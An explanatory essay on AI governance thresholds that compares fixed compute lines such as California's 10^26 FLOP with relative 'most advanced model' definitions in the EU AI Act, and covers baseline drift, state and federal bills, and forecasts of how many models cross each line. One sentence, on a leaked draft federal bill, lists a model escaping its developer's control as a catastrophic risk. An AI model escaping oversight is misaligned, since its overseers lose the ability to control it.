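# Absolute and Relative Capability Thresholds for AI, and How Baselines Drift

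## What makes a capability threshold absolute or relative?

In AI governance, a threshold is a line that triggers a legal duty, a safeguard or a decision when a model crosses it. Lawmakers and AI companies set thresholds because many of their rules apply only to the most powerful systems, and they need to decide which systems those are and when they require more protection.

Two laws now in force define their thresholds very differently. California's SB 53, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", chiefly those whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. A developer can check whether its model meets California's threshold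 by counting its own operations, but to apply the European phrase it also has to know what other developers have built.

California's number is an absolute threshold, meaning a fixed number or a fixed description of a capability that applies regardless of what other systems can do. The European phrase is a relative threshold, which compares a system with an anchor. The anchor can be another system, a group of systems or a state of the world. A dated anchor stays at a named system or year, such as the best AI models of 2023. A rolling anchor moves with time and is usually the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given moment. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven frontier models in May 2026 and stressed that the group changes constantly. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the boundary can also shift because it depends on the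 tools and permissions that people give a model, as well as on the model itself.

A single word can determine whether a threshold is absolute or relative. Before its 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, which defined frontier AI by the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". Read strictly, this definition permanently fixes the frontier at the level of 2023's models. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signed by sixteen companies, uses a nearly identical definition but omits "today's". In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) took the omission to imply that the frontier changes as models improve.

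### Four forms of rule

Let c be a model's score on some scale of capability, F(t) the frontier's score at time t, and t₀ a fixed date.

| Form | In words | The rule applies when |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The model reaches a fixed score T | c ≥ T |
| Dated anchor | The model matches the frontier of a fixed date | c ≥ F(t₀) |
| Rolling anchor | The model is within d points of the current frontier | c ≥ F(t) − d |
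| Step rule | The model beats the frontier by at least s points | c − F(t) ≥ s |

In the step rule, F(t) has to mean the frontier just before the new model appears, since otherwise nothing could ever exceed it.

A dated anchor is mathematically a constant, but evaluators can run the old system on a new test, so the threshold can remain usable after the test that first defined it is replaced. The May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 included such an anchor. It would have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained on more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Legislators removed the clause, and the governor later vetoed the bill. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains the clause as future-proofing. As training methods improved, later developers could reach the same performance with less computing, and the law would still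 cover them. But by the same paper's count, the best models of the time had used at most 5 × 10^25 operations, and Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* dates the first model over 10^26 to February 2025. The draft therefore relied on a model that, as far as anyone outside the labs knew, did not exist, and developers would have had to guess how well it would have performed.

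Rolling anchors are easier to find. The industry-funded Frontier Model Forum, in *Our mission*, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Both definitions measure the margin in time, whereas the formula above measures it in points. The two kinds of margin respond in opposite ways when the pace of progress changes. If progress slows, last year's best model is nearly level with this year's, so a one-year margin leaves very few systems in scope, as Brundage and colleagues point out. A ten-point margin would instead cover more systems, because models stay within ten points of the leader for longer.

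The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) contains a step rule close to the one in the table for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Releases that exceed the best closed models get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while releases level with them get standard evaluation protocols and shared guidance. In this rule, s is anything above zero, and the anchor is the closed frontier alone.

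### The same model under all four

Suppose, using invented figures, that the frontier is at 100 points and one new leading model raises it by 15 each year. Regulators set T at 110, the dated anchor at 100, d at 10 and s at 20. A model then scores 110.

| Year | Frontier | Rolling line | Rules that catch a score of 110 | Leader's gain on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 105 | absolute, dated, rolling | 15 |
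| 2 | 130 | 120 | absolute, dated | 15 |
| 3 | 145 | 135 | absolute, dated | 15 |
| 4 | 160 | 150 | absolute, dated | 15 |

The rolling rule covered the model in year 1 but no longer covers it in year 3, because other models got better. The model itself has not changed, and it can still do whatever harm it could do in year 1.

The step rule never triggers a review, because each leader beats the one before by 15 points, five short of the trigger. After four years the frontier is 60 points higher. If developers had covered the same 60 points in two leaps of 30, the rule would have triggered two reviews. A step rule therefore catches surprising jumps, which are sensible to watch for, but it ignores accumulated gains, so a developer can stay under it by releasing more often.

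### Three jobs

How much the distinction between absolute and relative thresholds matters depends on what a threshold is for, which is separate from what it measures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) sorts thresholds into those based on training compute (the number of operations used to train a model), capability, estimated risk and outcomes. Any of these can be absolute or relative. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists "relative capability" and "training compute" as alternative ways to define frontier AI, but compute thresholds can be relative too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) studies "frontier-connected" thresholds, which include every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far.

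One job of a threshold is to decide who is covered. Koessler and colleagues would use compute as a first filter, because developers can measure and forecast it early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously but thresholds are sharp cutoffs, so lawmakers have to compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what they can measure. A rolling anchor stops covering some models that are as capable as ever. Whether that is a mistake depends on why the law covered them. The Institute for Law & AI's paper describes an "epistemic" approach, in which regulators watch new models because nobody yet knows what they can do, much as American chemicals law treats any substance missing from an official list as new. On that reasoning, a model should drop out once regulators understand it. If the law covers a model because it has a dangerous ability, dropping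 it is a mistake, and California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Either way the damage is limited, because the regulator loses sight of a model that other rules may still restrain.

Thresholds are also used to trigger safeguards, and a rolling anchor does more harm there. The Frontier Model Forum's example of a capability threshold is a system that gives clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. With a rolling anchor, the developer of such a system must apply strong safeguards while it is near the frontier, but not once the leaders have moved far enough ahead, even though the instructions are as good as before. A rolling anchor can also trigger safeguards unnecessarily, because it always covers some developer, even when the best model in the world is harmless.

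One defense of letting safeguards lapse on an older model is that it adds little risk when stronger models are everywhere. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, as opposed to the total risk. Here the baseline is the situation without that model. The argument seems weakest to me in the most likely case, where the stronger models have safeguards and the old one no longer does, because an attacker then has every reason to pick the old one.

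Last, a threshold can mark the limit of acceptable risk, beyond which a developer must not go ahead. The Seoul signatories promised to name the points at which severe risks would be "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep risk below them. Other industries put numbers on such limits. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, and British nuclear power, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable. These limits do not rise when other operators become less safe. With a rolling anchor, the limit can rise, because a model is accepted if its risk is close to that of models already on the market, and it then becomes one of the models with which regulators compare the next.

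*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers most often express their limits of acceptable risk as capability thresholds, which also trigger safeguards. A company that loosens one of these thresholds to change when safeguards apply may also loosen its limit on acceptable risk.

### Anchoring the hazard and anchoring the safeguards

People who worry about drift often criticize rolling anchors, and for hazards the criticism is justified. If a developer may release any model whose hazard is at most H(t) + m, where H(t) is the hazard of the models already available and m is a small allowance, each release can raise H(t). This is baseline drift, a change in the baseline over time that lets the same comparison permit more capability or risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares it to a frog in slowly heating water. *Intolerable Risk Threshold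 Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. Whether the growth is exponential depends on the allowance. A fixed m produces linear growth, while an allowance of 10 percent per release compounds and more than doubles the permitted hazard after eight releases that use it in full.

A rolling anchor on safeguards, by contrast, makes the developer's duty stricter over time without anyone rewriting it. The developer's protection must be at least G(t), the best that others have achieved so far, which rises as protection improves. The Seoul signatories pledged to implement "current best practices", and SB 53 makes large developers describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Koessler and colleagues mention a similar, older rule from other industries, under which a risk is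 acceptable if the operator uses the "best available technology".

The term "state of the art" can tighten a rule or loosen it, depending on whether it describes the safeguards or the model they protect. But even a rule about safeguards can loosen if it is tied to the common practice of leading companies and those companies relax their precautions together. The best available protection may also be too weak for the hazard, so a developer could fully meet the standard while the remaining risk rises.

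### Why no threshold is purely absolute

Someone has to choose the measure, and its meaning can change even when the number stays the same. American export controls once defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial computers kept exceeding the limit, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit became obsolete, and according to the Institute for Law & AI's paper, the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years.

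Training compute has the same weakness. The paper treats it as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, but better training methods let developers get more capability out of the same 10^26 operations. Researchers correct for this with effective compute, which adjusts training compute for those improvements, but the adjustment requires a comparison with older methods, so the measure again depends on an anchor. The total also depends on what is counted. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but leaves out the computing a model uses while answering, which Brundage and colleagues describe as increasingly important.

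Thresholds described in words often contain an unstated comparison. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI referred to models that could substantially lower "the barrier of entry for non-experts" to making weapons, a phrase that implies a baseline without specifying it. Evaluators choose a baseline when they measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* notes that they typically compare the model with internet searches. As searching gets better, the same model shows less uplift.

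A threshold based on test scores depends on the choice of tests, weights and reference model. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) turned the phrase about the most advanced models into a number. They added up weighted scores on four public benchmarks and set the threshold at 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but left the actual choice of reference model to the regulator. Perfect marks on all four tests come to about 4.9 on their scale, so as models approach that ceiling, the measured frontier stops moving even if models keep improving. They recommend replacing tests that have reached this point and updating the threshold every six months, when some models may leave the class.

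Between updates, their relative threshold is a fixed number. California's threshold is also a fixed number, but each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition so that it applies to models "at the frontier". *Article 51* of the EU's act likewise provides for amending its thresholds "to reflect the state of the art". An absolute threshold with such a review clause can become a rolling anchor that changes only when officials update it.

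## Which laws fix a number, and which point to the most advanced models?

The European Union's AI Act defines its strictest class of models by comparison with the most advanced ones, and also sets a fixed number so that developers know when to notify regulators. American states use only a fixed number. The European combination is harder to follow because the standard for comparison changes as the most advanced models improve, while the number stays fixed.

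### The European definition and its number

The class is based on "high-impact capabilities", which *Article 3* of the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The article defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so the comparison also affects what counts as a systemic risk. Under a literal reading, a model that falls far behind the most advanced ones no longer has high-impact capabilities, and any danger it still poses is no longer a systemic risk.

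Article 3 also excludes any model that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting it on the market. On a strict reading, even a very strong unreleased system would not count among the "most advanced general-purpose AI models", so only models on the market would set the threshold for other developers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may read the exclusion more narrowly, since it considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its main training run, well before release.

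Under *Article 51*, a model enters the class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Recital 111* lists the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access among the grounds for designation. A model some way behind the most advanced ones can therefore enter the class if enough people use it.

In practice, whether a model falls into the Act's class depends mostly on the number. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Recital 111 calls this an "initial threshold" and includes the computing used for pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that, until the Commission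 adds other tests, a developer has to notify it only if the developer's model meets the threshold or if the developer uses enough additional computing to modify a model already in the class. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition, or after it learns that the model will. Companies allocate computing before training, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run begins. The regulator can therefore learn of a model before anyone knows what it can do, which would be impossible if the Act relied only on comparison with the most advanced models.

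### How a developer can rebut the presumption

Article 52 allows a developer to argue in its notification that, "exceptionally", its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can do this by showing that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer carries the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises it to add details such as the architecture, the amount of training data and the tools the model will use.

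The standard is high, because the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds 10^25, so a developer whose model is at 1.2 × 10^25 should have an easier time than one whose model is at 9 × 10^25, even if the benchmark scores are similar. At this stage, a developer cannot leave the class by pointing to safeguards it has added, because in the Commission's view the model still poses the risks those safeguards address.

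The developer's duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the developer learns of the decision, but the developer has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

### Can a model leave because the frontier has moved?

In its guidelines, the Commission says it expects the level that counts as high-impact to change over time and "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level of capabilities". Timing matters because the Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification".

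Developers of new models clearly benefit when the most advanced models improve. A developer that passes 10^25 with a middling model can argue that it is far behind the leaders and ask for an exemption from the start. The Act offers much less to a developer whose model was a leader at the time of notification to the Commission but has since fallen behind. Article 52 ties the developer's arguments to the notification and sets no later occasion for raising them. The developer also can't easily start again with an updated version, because the Commission regards everything the developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life. The developer must keep assessing and reducing systemic risk throughout that life.

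Article 52 allows reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated individually. Six months after the designation, the developer may request a reassessment, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer can ask again after another six months.

If the Commission designated a model because its capabilities were equivalent to those of the most advanced models, there is at least a plausible argument for reassessing it once newer models have surpassed it. The Commission does not have to agree to the reassessment, though, and if it does, it has to consider all the criteria for designation. A model with a very large number of users could therefore stay in the class long after better models had overtaken it.

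Developers have a regular procedure for asking the Commission to remove a model from the class if the Commission picked it out individually, but not if the model entered by exceeding the numerical threshold, even barely. In the second case, a developer could still argue from Article 3 that the definition no longer fits, and a court might agree. Under the text of the procedure, however, a classified model stays in the class until the Commission acts, even if the frontier moves. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the models in the class, so any removal should be visible.

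It could also act on many models at once by raising the number. If it chose 10^26, the presumption would no longer apply to a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, although the Act does not specify whether the model's earlier classification would lapse automatically. Hobbhahn and colleagues would set a benchmark threshold between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest model outside that group. They expect some models to drop out whenever the regulator updates the threshold. Even with benchmarks, the regulator would have to make the judgment that the definition calls for, deciding which models belong to the group before it could set the threshold.

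### How the Commission has used its power to amend

Under Article 51, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary. A delegated act lets the Commission change technical parts of a law without a new legislative process. The word "shall" suggests a duty, but the Commission's guidelines describe the provision as a power. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that the Commission may update the threshold so that it keeps singling out the most advanced models. The Commission can change the number and add benchmarks, but Article 51 does not let it rewrite the relative definition in Article 3.

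Governments have pushed the Commission to use this power. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and prominent voice on AI risk, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list, as LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

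Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act consolidated on July 27, 2026. Lawmakers amended other parts of the Act that month, but the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the changes did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models.

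The delay now has practical consequences because the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's definition moves with the most advanced models, but the number used to enforce it has not changed since negotiators chose it in 2023. More models therefore come under the presumption each year, and their developers have to rebut it case by case.

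### The fixed lines of California, New York and Illinois

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that this number was a placeholder, to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote more detailed technical conditions and began updating them regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California put the same number into SB 53 later that year.

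SB 53 uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has some duties, but Maldonado notes that the strictest apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Revenue is easy to check, and the threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance. But revenue measures the company rather than the model, so a small laboratory with the most dangerous model in the world would be exempt from the strictest rules until its revenue reached the threshold.

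New York's RAISE Act began with a more elaborate definition. Besides setting a similar compute threshold, it required that the computing used for training cost at least $100 million, and it covered distilled models, which developers make by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. Maldonado reports the two deletions together, but they have opposite effects on the law's scope. The Act now covers models that cross the compute threshold for less than $100 million, but it no longer covers small models that inherit much of a larger model's ability without crossing the threshold themselves.

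Illinois's SB 315 uses the same threshold as California's law. SB 315 and New York's amended RAISE Act both take effect at the start of 2027, when all three states will use the same threshold, one that federal officials had meant to replace.

California counts compute slightly differently from the EU. Its law includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but does not mention synthetic data, which Recital 111 of the EU AI Act lists. A developer that uses a lot of compute to generate training data with another model could therefore report a larger total to the EU than to California.

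The laws also differ in who can change the numbers. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York and Illinois also wrote the number into statute, so only their legislatures can change it unless they have given an agency that power. A federal agency or the European Commission could act faster, but a company might also find its decision easier to challenge.

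California's yearly review has no track record yet, since the department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. They must address both the compute figure and whether the law's definitions of a frontier developer and a large frontier developer still fit. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, counts which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. Maldonado criticizes the law for requiring only a yearly reassessment, when the Commission can change its own number.

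### International promises without a number

The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 also used a relative threshold, in nearly the same words as the British government's paper for the summit. It covered general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities in "today's most advanced models". Unlike the EU's definition, it also covered narrow systems, built for a particular kind of task, if they could have harmful capabilities at that level.

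The Seoul commitments, made six months later, omit the word "today's", which makes their wording closely resemble the AI Act's. Under the Act, the Commission can demand evidence and reject a developer's view of its own model. The companies set up no equivalent authority at Seoul, and each signatory decides for itself whether its models are still near the frontier. A company that fell behind could stop treating its models as frontier AI without notifying anyone, although it might be embarrassed if others disagreed.

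This flexibility may have been necessary to reach agreement on a voluntary promise, since sixteen companies from several countries were unlikely to settle on a list of benchmarks in time for a summit. But the Seoul text gives outsiders no reliable way to tell which models the promises cover in a later year.

### Two designs that American officials abandoned

The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 used 10^26 operations to set two thresholds. One was for training compute, and the other was for performance, fixed at the level that a model trained with that much compute would have reached in 2024. The bill let evaluators measure performance with whichever general benchmarks were common at the time of testing, so the tests could have changed while the standard stayed the same.

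The final version replaced that clause with a minimum training cost, so a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The Institute for Law & AI's paper points out that the cost requirement could only remove models from coverage, whereas the 2024 standard, as an alternative to the compute line, could only add them.

The bill's $100 million requirement would have excluded more models over time. If a single operation costs p dollars, $100 million buys 10^8/p operations, so the bill's effective threshold was the higher of 10^26 and 10^8/p. The two are equal when p is 10^-18. If the price then halves, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and if the price instead falls to a tenth, the threshold rises to 10^27. Training with 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million in 2024, so the requirement changed nothing at first. As computing got cheaper, the threshold would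 have started to rise without any official deciding to raise it.

From 2027, a state agency could have reset the compute figure, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill, so the two thresholds were never tested together. New York's RAISE Act originally had a cost requirement with the same structure, and removing it in March 2026 also removed the same hidden drift.

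The other abandoned design was part of a US export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. The rule restricted the export of the weights of closed models (the learned parameters that a developer keeps private) if training had used at least 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one.

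The exemption made sense as an export control, because keeping a model's weights from a foreign buyer achieves little if the buyer can download a better model for free. But it let anyone, including developers in the countries the rule was meant to restrain, raise the threshold by publishing a strong enough model. The threshold could not come back down, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, so this design has no track record either.

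### The two federal proposals

Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that two proposed federal bills would override all three state laws: SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. In October, *Politico* published a confidential draft of the second, a rival bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating to lawmakers.

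Hashim compares how the two are enforced but not which models they cover. The best evidence on coverage is the June discussion draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of. That draft, apparently the same text that Maldonado calls the Great American AI Act draft, matched California's definition. If the bill kept the figure in that definition, it would put into federal law the number that a federal order first used as a stopgap.

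Anthropic's draft sets a clear absolute threshold for a different decision, when the government may block a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. These figures do not rise when rival models become more dangerous, which is desirable in a limit on harm. But they are hard to use in advance, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a disaster of that size was imminent.

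Under both bills, outside evaluators would assess companies' models for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would set standards and licensing requirements for them, while Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves. Hashim also objects that the draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for what counts as a safe model. With the state laws gone, any stricter standard would need a new act of Congress. This is the main weakness of a fixed threshold in its most extreme form, because the same law would set the threshold and remove the other bodies that might have corrected it.

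Neither proposal is law. The FRONTIER Act was before Congress when the draft leaked. Anthropic later said it would rewrite the language on overriding state laws, which its head of federal affairs called "not precise enough".

### Few models or a certain line?

The choice between these designs depends partly on who can move the line, and the answer is not always a government.

| Rule | What sets the line | Who or what can move it |
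|---|---|---|
| EU definition | The most advanced models | Developers who release better ones |
| EU presumption | 10^25 operations | The European Commission |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with $500 million in revenue for the strictest duties | California's legislature |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | 10^26 operations, or the performance they bought in 2024 | California's legislature |
| SB 1047, final text | 10^26 operations and a cost of $100 million | A state agency from 2027, and the price of computing |
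| 2025 export rule | 10^26 operations and the best open-weight model | Anyone who publishes a better open-weight model |

Maldonado argues for a definition that changes over time, because a fixed compute threshold is on course to cover far more than the handful of exceptional systems lawmakers meant to regulate. Developers of harmless models would then pay for unnecessary audits and reports. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks and to update it regularly.

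That proposal aims to keep the category small and to cover the models that could do serious damage, and these aims can conflict. If dangerous abilities spread as AI advances, a definition based on those abilities will cover more models each year, and keeping the category small will mean dropping some that are still dangerous. A regulator with limited staff might have to do that anyway, but it would be better for the regulator to admit that it is choosing which models to examine than to treat the ones it drops as safe.

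One argument for a fixed threshold is legal certainty, since developers and regulators do not first have to agree on which of the world's models are the best. Under the Commission's procedure, by contrast, developers have to submit forecasts and benchmark results to prove how their models compare with rivals' models, which they may know only from the outside. American agencies face a further difficulty because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which courts had accepted agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. An agency that reinterpreted a phrase such as "most advanced" every year would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than one adjusting a number that Congress had expressly told it to adjust.

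A fixed threshold like SB 53's also keeps a model covered, whatever its rivals release, until legislators change the definition. Under the Seoul wording, a model can lose coverage because another developer releases a more advanced one. The EU's approach is in between, since its threshold rises on its own but a classified model still seems to need a Commission decision before it loses that status. Requiring a decision is a valuable protection in a law that triggers safeguards, and it would be stronger if the Act also required the Commission to assess whether an overtaken model had become any less dangerous.

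Fixed numbers have no similar protection against capable models that never reach the threshold. A developer that learns to get the same abilities from less computing can stay below 10^26 operations while its model becomes as capable as those above it. This can happen without any official's approval.

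## What happens to fixed and moving compute lines as AI advances?

As AI advances, a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, many of them well behind the frontier. It also misses a growing number of capable models, because developers keep finding ways to train them with less compute. Tying the threshold to the largest training run keeps the number of covered models manageable, but causes it to miss even more of these capable models.

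### How outsiders estimate training compute

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled. It is the total number of operations used in training, not the speed of the chips. A developer can count it from its own records. Outsiders can estimate it if they know how many parameters the model has and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it was trained on, since training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If a developer has disclosed its hardware instead, outsiders can multiply the number of chips by their working speed and the length of the run.

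Many leading developers disclose neither. For some of their models, the research group Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating scores to compute among models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute from its score. It takes the median of these estimates across tests. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Only nine of the 33 entries on its list of models above 10^25 operations carry the label "high-precision".

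The method also assumes that a developer is about as efficient as its peers. If a company gets the same scores with a third of the compute, outsiders will estimate that it used three times as much as it did. Epoch AI gave no figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro partly because newer training methods would have made the estimate too high. Estimates from test scores are therefore least reliable for unusually efficient models, which are also the ones a fixed threshold is most likely to miss.

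Regulators tolerate this because compute predicts capability fairly well. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the underlying finding as a power law, in which a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls predictably as developers add compute, parameters and data. In its simplest form, loss is proportional to C^(−b), where C is training compute. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent.

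What a model can do for its users improves less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, then improved abruptly. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. That explanation may not reassure regulators, because in many dangerous tasks only complete success matters.

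### A fixed threshold covers more models every year

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They assumed total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, with 40 percent of it used to train released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 percent of training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions and got the medians below, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

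| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The growth speeds up, with the median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 rising by 22 in 2025 and by 48 in 2028. Raising the threshold only delays the increase, since by the end of 2028 the forecast has more models above 10^27 than it had above 10^25 four years earlier.

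Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 through 2023, and every actual count fell inside the predicted range. The test is weaker than it sounds because they built the model using data from the same years.

Epoch AI's later counts are a better test of the forecast. It counted 24 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, compared with a forecast of 23. Its published list has 33 models but runs only to mid-2025, and the forecast was 45 by the end of that year. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, so the true total might already have been as high as 55. It lists only two models above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

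Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. For 2030, it forecasts 235 in its middle scenario, 61 if investment stalls and 528 if AI booms. The two forecasts agree partly because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which omits unannounced models and counts a base model and its later versions as one.

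A law could therefore cover more models, especially if it treats heavily modified versions as new ones. It could also cover fewer, since European rules, for example, would not apply to a model available only in China. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick says that California reviews its definitions every year because more and more models could cross the threshold.

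Both forecasts assume that developers will keep making their training runs much larger. That was reasonable in early 2025, but the counts at 10^26 could be too high if companies improve their models mainly by training them more efficiently. A lower count would help a regulator with few staff, but it would not mean there were fewer capable models.

### Efficient training takes capable models out of range

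Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. A capability that takes C operations today will take C/g^t after t years. If g is 3, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. A developer could then reach the same capability and stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

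*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an older estimate that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, g is about 2.5 and a tenfold saving takes two and a half years. The current rate may be higher. In a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that training methods new in 2026 gave about a threefold gain. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years, though bigger training runs could account for part of that.

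On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Some took considerably less. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's computing power, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

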